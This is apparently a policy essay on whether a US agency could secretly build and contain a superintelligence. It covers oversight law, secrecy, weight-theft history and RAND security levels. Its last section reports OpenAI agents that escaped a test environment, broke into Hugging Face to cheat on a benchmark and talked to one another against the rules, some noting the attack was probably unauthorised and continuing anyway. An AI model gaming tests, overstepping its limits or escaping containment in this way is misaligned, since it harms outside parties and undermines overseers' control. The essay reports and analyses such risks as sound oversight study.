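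The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report will also consider how much responsibility the federal government should have for the technology, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Hindustan Times, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the Force will review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents but leave the management of risks mainly to industry. The president can extend the Force's work or hand it to an agency.

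Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* confirms that the Force will not be a research laboratory, and it would be an unlikely place to hide one because its participants include outside investors and it plans to consult religious groups. It matters more that Clayton holds both jobs. As intelligence director he can create special access programmes and oversees the national intelligence budget, and as head of the Force he has an innocent reason to meet the heads of AI companies. He has also said that "the risk of not being first is high", which is evidence of a motive to speed up American AI, but publicly the administration has done this by helping the companies.

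The main addition since October is a second task force, at the Justice Department. Attorney General Todd Blanche set it up in a memorandum of 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* says it will coordinate cases against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. The task force includes the FBI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes a statement in which Blanche said American innovators would continue to power AI development. Prosecutors can help protect a company's model from thieves, but this gives the government no control over it.

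### "The Project"

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a much bigger role for the government. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after.

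Aschenbrenner expected the government's relationship with the AI companies to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps in a joint venture that included the cloud providers. He thought the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, without soldiers having to seize them. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would probably have to approve trillions of dollars for chips and power.

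He gave several reasons. Private companies could not protect the weights from Chinese spies, because that would take intrusive vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres. A system with such military power also needed a proper chain of command, and he thought it absurd to leave a chief executive in charge of it. Competing companies would also be tempted to neglect safety, while a single project could use some of its lead to work on safety.

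Aschenbrenner expected officials to move slowly at first and then very quickly, as they had in the pandemic, when Congress approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. He thought a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, would help convince them. Models that can almost do this now exist, and the government has responded with contracts, export controls and a task force that defers to industry. His deadline has not passed, but so far the government has been less eager to take over than he expected.

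Congress had already received a formal proposal of this kind in November 2024. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI its first recommendation. The non-binding recommendation included multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest defence priority for the supplies they needed.

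Neither project would be secret in the way the Manhattan Project was, because outsiders would know that it existed and who worked for it. The commission asked for its programme in a public report, and Aschenbrenner's version involves trillions of dollars and a coalition of democracies. The government could still hide the project's methods and progress.

### How often the government controls an invention

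History gives a rough idea of how likely government control is. One exploratory study covered 27.5 important technologies invented between 1880 and 2023 and assessed whether the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying each one. It used fractions for inventions with several developers, such as the digital computer.

| Technologies | Number | Share the US government controlled |
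|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 28% |
| From the First World War to the end of the Cold War | 15.5 | 35% |
| Other years | 12 | 19% |
| Cost equivalent to more than $1 billion today | 8 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 24% |

The study then adjusted the overall figure to fit AI. It came to about 30% assuming a cold war between the United States and China for the next ten years, and about 20% assuming peace. Giving expensive technologies three times as much weight, because frontier AI is expensive, produced 31%. These adjustments make little difference, but the list included only eight expensive technologies, so changing the verdict on one would move the 38% figure for that group by more than 12 points. The list also leaves out obvious cases such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.

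These figures should probably be lower for an intelligence agency's secret project, because they cover the whole government, including work done in the open. The government also finished most of its inventions with its own employees, and contractors completed only 22%. In AI, companies already have the staff, the chips and a working product, so an official who wants control would have to take it from them.

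### What the government can make a company do

The June order showed how quickly the government can act against an AI company. On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Within hours the company disabled public and commercial access to its most advanced models, though some American partners in Project Glasswing kept the preview version, according to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Anthropic probably switched the models off for nearly everyone because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign.

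The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had got a Mythos-class model to describe restricted cyberattack methods. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with the treasury secretary. Within a week Anthropic and the White House were working on a shared way to score such failures. On 21 June Trump said that he no longer saw Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a threat to national security. By September Anthropic was releasing new models to the public again.

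The government also used the "supply chain risk" label, which threatened Anthropic's own contracts and its business with other military suppliers. It can offer a company money, cleared staff and protection from spies too. None of these measures gives the government a model. Export controls stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos 5, so parts of the NSA lost access to it.

An order like this could still be useful cover for a takeover. Employees and customers would normally ask why a company's best model had disappeared, and the company could cite the national security order as the reason. It could then keep developing the model for an agency on a classified network. There is no sign that this happened in June. If it had, it would be odd for the NSA to lose access, although the compartment objection applies here as well.

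### Why a government project is not inevitable

Governments have let private companies develop most of the technologies that armies depend on. Tanks and missiles need electricity and steel, but the US government never gathered the country's electrical engineers at a secret site. It buys general-purpose products and keeps the last few steps of weapons development secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees so much of the work, from the raw material to the finished weapon.

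The NSA's use of Mythos fits the ordinary pattern fairly well. Other organisations had the same model or a similar one. The NSA's advantage came from what it could add to the model, such as its knowledge of foreign networks, its intercepts and its experienced hackers, which it already knows how to keep secret. If this pattern continues, an agency has little reason to take over the companies that make AI.

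The comparison with electricity fails if the model itself becomes the weapon. A spy could steal a model by copying a file, which is impossible with a power station. A superintelligence might also need very little added to it to design weapons or break into networks. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to control the weights and the people who know how to make them.

By then a takeover might be too late. If several companies had similar systems and their methods were widely known, seizing one would give the government only a short lead. A takeover is more likely if there is a long gap between AI that frightens officials and AI that can improve itself, and if the second kind needs so much hardware that the government can control who has it.

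### Which parts of a takeover could be secret

The government could not hide a merger of the leading laboratories. Thousands of employees would know, investors would want to be paid, and customers would notice that competing products had become one. Colleagues and families would notice if a few hundred well-known researchers moved to a guarded site, and foreign intelligence services would be looking for such a move. Officials could hide only the purpose, for example by saying that the researchers were improving the security of federal computers.

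A quiet arrangement with one company would be much easier to hide. The company would keep selling its ordinary models while a small team gave the agency a stronger one, or one that the public would get months later. A few executives, the cleared engineers and some people at the cloud provider would know. Others at the company might know that it worked for the government, but not which model the agency had or what it could do. PRISM worked somewhat like this for six years, though its companies supplied their users' messages rather than their best technology.

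The further training on classified material could be the best-hidden part, because the company's engineers might not be allowed to see the results. But to build a superintelligence, the agency would soon need many more chips and more of the company's best researchers, which would be harder to hide.

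## Who would have to be told: law, oversight and disclosure

Federal law would require the NSA to tell some members of Congress about a secret AI project, in most cases before it started. No law would require the agency to tell the public, and several would help it refuse to. How many people in Congress it must tell depends largely on what kind of programme officials set up. Suppose the NSA's director wants to spend $4.5 billion on 100,000 chips and train a model that outperforms every human expert.

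### Approval and the duty to inform

The director would need the agreement of the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), but no federal statute requires a licence to train a model. The president would not have to sign anything, though he would probably hear about a purchase this big.

The agency would also have to inform Congress. Section 3092 of title 50 of the U.S. Code requires agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities, including significant activities they only plan to carry out. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed* traces the phrase to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Congress passed that act a year after most of its members had learned about the atomic bomb from the news.

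A $4.5 billion project would count as significant, but the duty to report it has limits. It applies only as far as "due regard" for protecting sensitive secrets allows. Agencies generally have 14 days to give notice, but that period starts when they decide an activity should be reported (Congressional Research Service, 2019). On very sensitive programmes, they have sometimes briefed only the "Gang of Four", the chairmen and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. The White House told only a few congressional leaders about Stellar Wind.

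A stricter rule would apply if the NSA put the project in a controlled access programme, the intelligence agencies' version of a special access programme. The agency's head may not create one, or add a compartment to one, before notifying the intelligence committees, the appropriations committees and the four party leaders in Congress. The DNI must then brief them on it at least twice a year. Congress wrote this rule in 2022 and in December 2024 added a ban on spending national intelligence money on a new programme before the notice goes out, as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4443, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) had proposed.

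The section contains no waiver. The committees it names have well over 100 members in total, though far fewer would attend the briefing. By comparison, seven members officially knew about the Manhattan Project. The agency could avoid the rule by giving the project an ordinary Top Secret marking, but then many more of its own staff might be able to read about it.

An agency could give the committees a brief notice that truthfully described the model's purpose but left out how capable it expected the model to become. A member who didn't know what to ask might never find out. The committees can refuse the money, but they have no veto. The Senate Intelligence Committee report on the 1980 oversight bill quotes wording under which an agency must inform the committees but needn't wait for their approval.

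### The eight-member rule

The law now lets a president limit notice to eight members of Congress only for covert action, although people often say this option applies to any very secret programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the rule dates from 1980, and the eight members, known as the "Gang of Eight", are the Gang of Four and the four party leaders. The 1980 wording covered any significant planned intelligence activity, so it would have included an AI project. Congress limited the option to covert action when it rewrote the law in 1991.

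The U.S. Code defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Training a model in Utah doesn't meet that definition. The definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, so the NSA could use the finished system to break codes or read foreign networks without carrying out a covert action. Using the system to wreck a rival's data centre would probably be covert action, unless lawyers called the attack a traditional military activity, which the definition also excludes.

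For a covert action, the president must sign a written finding that it supports a foreign policy aim and is important to national security. He must normally report the finding to both intelligence committees before the action begins. If he tells only the Gang of Eight, he must give them his reasons in writing and tell the other committee members that a finding exists and roughly what it concerns. Every 180 days he must either show the finding to all the committee members or restate his reasons for not doing so, and there is no limit on how many times he can restate them.

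A president who wanted to tell only eight people might therefore have a reason to describe an AI project as preparation for covert action. The statute offers a little support for this, since it mentions research and development when explaining what counts as a significant new step in an approved operation. But the description would be hard to justify for a general-purpose model, and if the NSA used a controlled access programme, the separate notice requirement for those programmes would still apply.

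Presidents have stretched these rules before. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding for secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress. Members learned about the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. The law required then, as it does now, that a president who gave no advance notice inform the committees "in a timely fashion". It does not define how long that is.

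### Special access programmes and the waiver

The Secretary of Defense could instead run the project as a special access programme. Before starting one, the Defense Department must notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses of Congress, including the appropriations subcommittees on defence, and then wait 30 days (10 U.S.C. § 119).

The law also requires yearly reports on each programme's purpose, milestones and cost. The secretary can waive the inclusion of any detail that would harm national security, and give it only to the chairman and senior minority member of each committee. At most 12 members of Congress receive the full details of these "waived programmes", counting the two subcommittees separately.

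The waiver doesn't cover the 30-day notice, so officials can't lawfully use it to start a programme that nobody in Congress knows about. But according to an editorial note in the Code, the requirement for yearly reports ended on 31 December 2021, although the department may have kept sending them.

The intelligence committees are not on the Pentagon's list. In August 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programmes were hindering oversight. Its complaint was about space, but an AI project shared between the NSA and the rest of the Pentagon could cause the same problem, because one committee might know about the chips and another about the model's uses.

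The most permissive rule applies to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Its laboratories own some of the government's largest supercomputers. Under *50 USC 2426*, the agency's head can waive the requirement to notify the committees and wait, and tell only their chairmen and senior minority members. Officials who wanted to inform as few people as possible without breaking the law might do better to put the machines at one of these laboratories than at Fort Meade.

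| Kind of project | Who in Congress must hear | When | How officials can limit this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intelligence activity | Intelligence committees | Once the agency decides it is significant | "Due regard" for secrecy |
| Controlled access programme | Intelligence and appropriations committees, four party leaders | Before it starts | No waiver in the section |
| Covert action | Intelligence committees | Normally before it starts | Eight members, or later notice with reasons |
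| Pentagon special access programme | Armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days before it starts | Some details to at most 12 members |
| Nuclear agency's special access programme | Armed services and appropriations committees | Before it starts | Chairmen and senior minority members only |

### Where the money appears

The NSA can spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorised it. Nearly all the amounts in the yearly authorisation act are in a classified schedule, which the Senate Intelligence Committee says has the legal status of public law. Our imagined project would be a few lines in that schedule, perhaps under computing or signals analysis, with a longer explanation in the budget papers sent to the committees.

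The director could move money from another activity instead of waiting for the next budget. The new use would have to be a higher priority than the old one. It would also have to meet a sudden need, make a programme more effective or increase efficiency. The DNI or the Secretary of Defense would have to notify the committees. The director could not spend money on something Congress had refused to fund.

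The committees don't seem able to follow all of this money. According to the House's fiscal 2027 intelligence bill, as reported in Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), the amount missing from the budget papers the committees receive "is significant". Agencies have had to produce audited accounts since 2014, and only one has passed an audit cleanly. The bill would forbid agencies to conceal financial information from the intelligence committees, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*.

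With poor accounts, the agency could hide a few hundred million dollars more easily than $4.5 billion, but it might not need the larger sum. If a company trained the model at its own expense, as in the quiet arrangement described earlier, the committees might see only a contract for AI services like those they already fund.

The public sees even less. The request for fiscal 2027 is $81.9 billion, the same figure that the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives for fiscal 2026. A project funded with money from other programmes wouldn't change the total.

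Members who read the classified schedule can't easily argue about it. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed two amendments to the classified annex because of activities that troubled him. The chairman ruled them late, and the committee upheld his ruling by 9 votes to 8. Wyden and Senator Martin Heinrich then voted against the bill and published a short statement saying they were worried about certain classified activities, which they couldn't identify. Nothing suggests that AI was involved.

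Such statements are still worth reading. In 2011 Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government secretly interpreted its surveillance law. Snowden's leaks showed what Wyden meant two years later. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there, so a senator could describe a secret AI project on the Senate floor, but would risk losing access to secrets and being punished by colleagues.

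### What a citizen could find out

A citizen could start with the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The NSA would refuse. The act exempts properly classified information and information protected by other statutes. One such statute, passed in 1959, protects information about the NSA's activities and staff even when it isn't classified. Another exemption covers a company's trade secrets.

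The agency would probably refuse to confirm or deny that it had records of a superintelligence, as the CIA did with records about the *Glomar Explorer*. Judges usually accept this response when admitting that the records exist would reveal a secret, but they may reject it if officials have already discussed the subject in public. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because the president and other officials had spoken about the strikes publicly. If an official boasted about the NSA's "Super Intelligence", that might not be enough for a court to reject the agency's refusal, since the label can mean any AI.

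Congress may soon close another source of public information. According to its text, the Senate bill would exempt anything AI developers share under the NSA's planned pilot programme from public records laws, including state laws. This would encourage companies to report attacks on their models, but it would also keep their letters to the agency secret even if they contained nothing classified.

Suing the government would be no easier. Under the state-secrets privilege, the head of a department can ask a judge to exclude evidence because revealing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court accepted the modern form of the privilege in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed when a bomber crashed while testing secret equipment. The widows asked for the accident report, but the justices let the Air Force withhold it without reading it themselves. The report,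 released decades later, described poor maintenance and contained very little about the equipment.

The state secrets privilege can cover facts that are widely believed. In 2022 the US Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a prison in Poland, although the European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison existed. A journalist's convincing account of an AI project would therefore not force the government to discuss the project in court.

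People who worked on the project would also have to submit their writing for review before publishing it, possibly for the rest of their lives. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without showing it to the agency first. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it, even though the government hadn't claimed that the book contained secrets. An engineer at a company who signed the same kind of agreement to work on a classified model would need approval to publish a memoir, or perhaps a research paper, that discussed the work.

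### Could AI be "born secret"?

Under a rule specific to nuclear weapons, the Atomic Energy Act treats information about how to design or make them as "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, without anyone having to classify it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and in principle it includes an idea that a private physicist has at home.

Ordinary classification is narrower, because the executive order behind it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. If a company's researcher found a way to train a superintelligence on a small cluster, officials couldn't simply declare the idea secret. They could try to buy it, put a secrecy order on a patent application or ask the company to keep quiet, as the NSA did with IBM. Congress would have to pass a new law to treat AI like nuclear weapons.

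The born-secret rule has had only one serious test. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had never held a clearance and worked from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech.

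Supporters of such a law could argue that a short recipe for superintelligence would be at least as dangerous as the design of a bomb, and that waiting for an official to classify it would be too late. But it would be hard to decide which ideas the law should cover. The secret part of bomb design is a narrow subject with few other uses, and nearly all the experts worked for the government when it wrote the rule. AI research has thousands of authors in many countries, and the same method may improve both a chatbot and a weapon. A law broad enough to cover the dangerous ideas would also make it a crime to discuss much harmless work, including work on making AI safe.

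A narrower law covering the weights of particular models would be easier to defend. The nuclear rule may already apply to some AI output. If a model produced a new design for a nuclear weapon, the design would probably be Restricted Data from that moment, even if nobody present had a clearance.

### What AI laws leave out

AI laws would add almost nothing to these rules. The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company does the work. If a company also sells the system to hospitals, the act applies to that use, but it doesn't cover a model that exists only on an intelligence agency's network.

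California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The imagined NSA run of 3.4 × 10^26 operations would be more than three times that threshold if a company carried it out. Large developers must publish their safety plans and send the state risk summaries for models they use internally. These requirements might not reveal an unreleased superintelligence, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and companies may black out parts of what they publish to protect national security.

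New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state can regulate a federal agency without permission from Congress. Either law might still produce a clue if the same company had an accident with a related commercial model.

The closest federal policy to the subject was a national security memorandum President Biden signed in October 2024. In it, he directed agencies to adopt frontier AI faster, and the NSA and others to run classified tests of companies' models. The memorandum had a classified annex and came with rules that banned some uses of AI and required yearly lists of risky ones. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda. He didn't revoke this one that day, and its standing since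 then is uncertain. A president can withdraw or replace such a memorandum without telling the public.

A more useful provision in the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would require the DNI to report any novel use of AI to the intelligence committees before an agency deployed it. The committees could then learn about a superintelligence before analysts started using it. But according to the Senate committee's summary, the duty depends on deployment, and a system can be dangerous while engineers are still training and testing it.

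### Whistleblowers

An employee who thought the project was illegal or dangerous could lawfully go to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. A 1998 law also lets employees report an "urgent concern" to Congress through the inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency's head and get instructions on how to contact them securely.

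Safety worries fit this law badly. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a violation of the law or a deficiency in how an agency runs a classified activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. Switching off a required alarm would clearly count. An employee's belief that nobody should build a superintelligence would probably be a difference of opinion. Most real complaints would fall between the two, such as a complaint that managers had moved to a larger model before anyone understood worrying test results.

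Officials can also block a complaint. In 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine both credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress because the Justice Department said it wasn't an urgent concern under the law. Congress received it only after the dispute became public. For an AI project, the director who received the complaint might be the official who created the programme.

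The law forbids agencies to dismiss whistleblowers or revoke their clearances in retaliation, but whistleblowers usually have to seek a remedy from inspectors general and agency heads rather than an ordinary court. In May 2026 the Senate committee voted 9 to 8 against an amendment by Wyden that would have restored further protections from the committee's earlier bills. It kept a rule that employees must get their security instructions within seven days. Wyden objected that some people don't want the directors to see their complaints at all, for fear of retaliation.

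The House bill would give the intelligence agencies' inspector general law-enforcement powers. According to Federal News Network, Christopher Fox, who holds the job, wrote in a statement for a closed meeting in June that such powers could have exposed past abuses sooner and protected whistleblowers. The powers wouldn't help much if nobody on the project trusted his office.

Staff have no lawful way to give classified information to the press. Thomas Drake, who spoke to a reporter about Trailblazer, faced charges under the Espionage Act in 2010. The case collapsed the next year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but he had already lost his career. US law doesn't let a leaker argue in defence that the public needed to know. California's SB 53 protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it doesn't allow them to reveal classified information.

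### Is the secrecy justified?

The usual defence of secrecy is that rivals read whatever the public reads. China could learn from a published account of the project which methods work, where the machines are and whom to recruit. Publication might also provoke sabotage. Telling more people in Congress also adds risk, because each extra member or aide is another possible source for a foreign service. These are good reasons to hide the weights, the training methods and the networks the agency wants to break into.

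The reasons for keeping the project secret are weaker reasons to keep out everyone who could check whether the system is safe. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee (2026), says his committee has a greater responsibility to oversee intelligence agencies because their work is concealed. But its members would depend on briefings from the people who wanted the project to continue. They could ask whether the model had passed its tests, but they would have little way of knowing whether the tests were any good. If the system escaped, it could harm millions of people who had never had a chance to object.

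A secret project can still have outside checks. The nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's designs in secret. Since 1988, an independent board has examined safety at the government's nuclear weapons plants. Its staff have clearances, and it publishes many of its warnings without revealing how the weapons work. Congress could create a similar board for classified AI, with its own engineers and the right to test models during training. Current reporting laws would require officials only to inform Congress of an NSA project.

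## Whether an agency could keep the system under control

An agency could lose control of a superintelligence in two ways. Somebody could copy its weights, or the system could act outside the limits its operators had set. Intelligence agencies have a long and mostly poor record of preventing theft. The evidence on whether AI systems stay within their limits is much newer and comes from companies.

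An agency would also have to contain the system for longer than it had to hide the project, because it would have to guard the weights for as long as a stolen copy could do harm. If the chance of losing them were 10% a year, the chance of losing them within five years would be about 41%.

### What the agencies have lost

On 13 August 2016 a Twitter account called Shadow Brokers announced an auction of hacking tools stolen from the NSA and posted a genuine free sample. Over the next year the group released a large share of the agency's hacking tools, including whole kits for getting past firewalls and into Windows and Linux computers, according to *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a *New York Times* report reprinted in the Star-Advertiser. None of the files dated from after 2013. Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, thought a criminal would have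 used the tools instead of waiting three years to release them, and suspected a foreign state.

Investigators first suspected that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them, according to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016). That can't explain the whole leak, because the Shadow Brokers also had manuals and presentations that no hacker would take on an operation. The FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home 50 terabytes of files and kept some of them in an unlocked shed. But the Shadow Brokers kept publishing after his arrest, and the authorities never publicly linked him to the group, according to SecurityWeek's *Mystery of NSA Leak Lingers as Stolen Document Case Winds Up*. *Ghost hackers* (2026) reports that, ten years later, nobody has faced charges for the leak.

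Other people soon used the stolen tools. One tool, EternalBlue, helped to spread WannaCry, ransomware that locked computers around the world in 2017, according to CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*. Attacks with the tools forced hospitals in three countries to turn patients away and cost FedEx $300 million. The NSA had to replace much of its arsenal, and it polygraphed its own staff while looking for a traitor.

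The CIA suffered the largest data loss in its history in April 2016, when Joshua Schulte, a developer at its Center for Cyber Intelligence, copied the centre's archive of hacking tools and sent it to WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks began publishing it in March 2017 as Vault 7 and Vault 8. Schulte was angry with his managers, who had caught him giving himself access to a project they had taken him off and had only given him a warning. The theft cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars, and a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years for it and other crimes, according to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*.

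The CIA's own *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data were stolen. The range is so wide because nobody had been recording what users did on the network. Staff shared administrator passwords, and most of the sensitive tools were not compartmented. The network nevertheless met every security requirement the CIA had at the time. The agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year later. If a foreign state had taken the files and not published them, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

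The third case needed no technical skill. Jack Teixeira, who looked after computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted hundreds of pages of classified documents on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023. According to Good Morning America, the documents went first to a small group and then spread much more widely, which is how officials noticed them in April 2023. Colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he had no reason to read. CBS News (2023) reports that members of his unit failed to act properly after at least four security incidents, and that the Guard disciplined 15 people. His wing commander lost his post and the Air Force gave the intelligence group's mission to other units, according to WKNO FM (2023). Teixeira got 15 years in prison.

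In all three cases, the agency learned how much it had lost from someone who made the material public. A foreign service that stole a superintelligence's weights would not publish them, so the agency might never find out about the theft.

A screening programme that admits only loyal Americans would not have prevented any of the known insider thefts. Martin, Schulte, Teixeira and Snowden were all citizens with security clearances.

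### Would model weights be easier to guard?

In one way, a superintelligence's weights would be easier to keep from leaking than hacking tools. A hacking tool has to run on somebody else's computer to be useful, and each use gives the target a chance to find it. Weights can stay on one closed network permanently. Only a few people would need permission to copy them, whereas hundreds had access to the NSA's tools by 2017.

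The size of a model's weights also gives some protection against theft, but only a limited amount. A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte if each weight needs one byte. The CIA's investigators thought that Schulte had probably failed to get the finished versions of the tools, partly because the folder that held them was several terabytes and harder to move. That folder was also better protected, so it isn't clear how much its size mattered. Martin's hoard took up as much space as 50 one-terabyte models.

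The agencies have since tightened their rules. The NSA monitors its staff more closely, but its head of security told reporters in 2019 that the risk from insiders "will never be down to zero". That risk is acceptable for most secrets, because a single stolen document rarely ruins an agency, but the theft of a superintelligence could.

### RAND's five levels, and where the companies stand

In 2024 the research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which described 38 ways to steal a model and set out five levels of security. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

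| Security level | Strongest attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state services, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state services, when the target is a top priority |

A superintelligence would need level 5, because every rival's best hackers would try to steal it. The measures for this level include keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, inspecting devices constantly and formally proving that key hardware works as designed. RAND thought that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it. Those agencies could give useful advice, but the CIA network that Schulte stole from would not have met level 3.

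No AI company is publicly known to have reached the fifth level. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its models in May 2025, it did not claim that the measures would stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

The harshest assessment is *America's Superintelligence Project*, which Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI published in April 2025 after interviewing more than 100 specialists. They think China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. Insiders told them that foreign states regularly stole model weights, and one researcher repeated his colleagues' joke that they worked for "the leading Chinese AI lab". The Harrises also worry that many researchers are Chinese nationals, whom Beijing can pressure through their families.

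In November 2024, former special forces soldiers toured an AI data centre. One of them thought that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could knock out the $2 billion site, and its head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Cheap additions to the building could have ruled out the simplest versions of the attack.

The Harrises found the supply of parts harder to fix. Nearly every server has a small chip that monitors its temperature and power, even when the server is off, and whoever controls that chip has privileged access to the server. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of these chips. Most transformer substations contain Chinese parts. A former intelligence official told the Harrises that the only sure defence was to control every step from the mine to the finished building, which no agency could do in secret.

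These findings call for some caution because most of the sources are anonymous, the Harrises have blacked out many of the details, and no outsider can check the claim that China has penetrated all the laboratories. The Harrises also favour a government-backed project in a new, specially secured data centre that works closely with operations to disrupt China's efforts, and their case for it becomes stronger the worse the companies' security looks. The weak points they describe in buildings and hardware are more believable than the sweeping claim about spies, because they name the kinds of equipment involved and other engineers can investigate the problems.

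The argument that a national project would be safer than a company depends partly on the government having better security. It would probably have better guards, vetting and isolated networks. But the Shadow Brokers and Vault 7 files came from the NSA's and the CIA's own hacking units, which had more reason than almost anyone to know how data is stolen.

### Mythos and the classified networks

A secret superintelligence would probably run on a classified network, and such networks may have flaws that an AI could find quickly. In June 2026, an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic had run the test with intelligence agencies.

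Senator Mark Warner had already made a stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June. Citing the head of the NSA, he said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The official said that Mythos had found flaws, which is only the first step in a break-in, and did not say that it had managed the rest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, adds that the agencies were testing their own defences and that nobody claims an outsider got in. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear which version is right.

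Even the weaker version makes containment look harder. Mythos is not a superintelligence, and more than 100 security experts wrote to the government that it was "not uniquely good" at such work, so rival states may soon have something similar. The flaws could help a foreign service break in or a contained model escape. But an agency that finds a flaw first can repair it, and the test may have left the networks safer. Whether it did depends on how quickly the agencies repair old systems, which they don't publish.

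### When the system itself gets out

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for developers. The test measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had loosened their safeguards for it. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

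The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, because they were trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents also discussed tasks with one another, which they were not supposed to do, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the intrusion gained them nothing. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on anyway.

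The order in which people found out is the most useful part of the story for a secret project:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages and using the internet against the rules |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage the agents had caused, without understanding the wider problem, and the tests soon resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
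| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its part |

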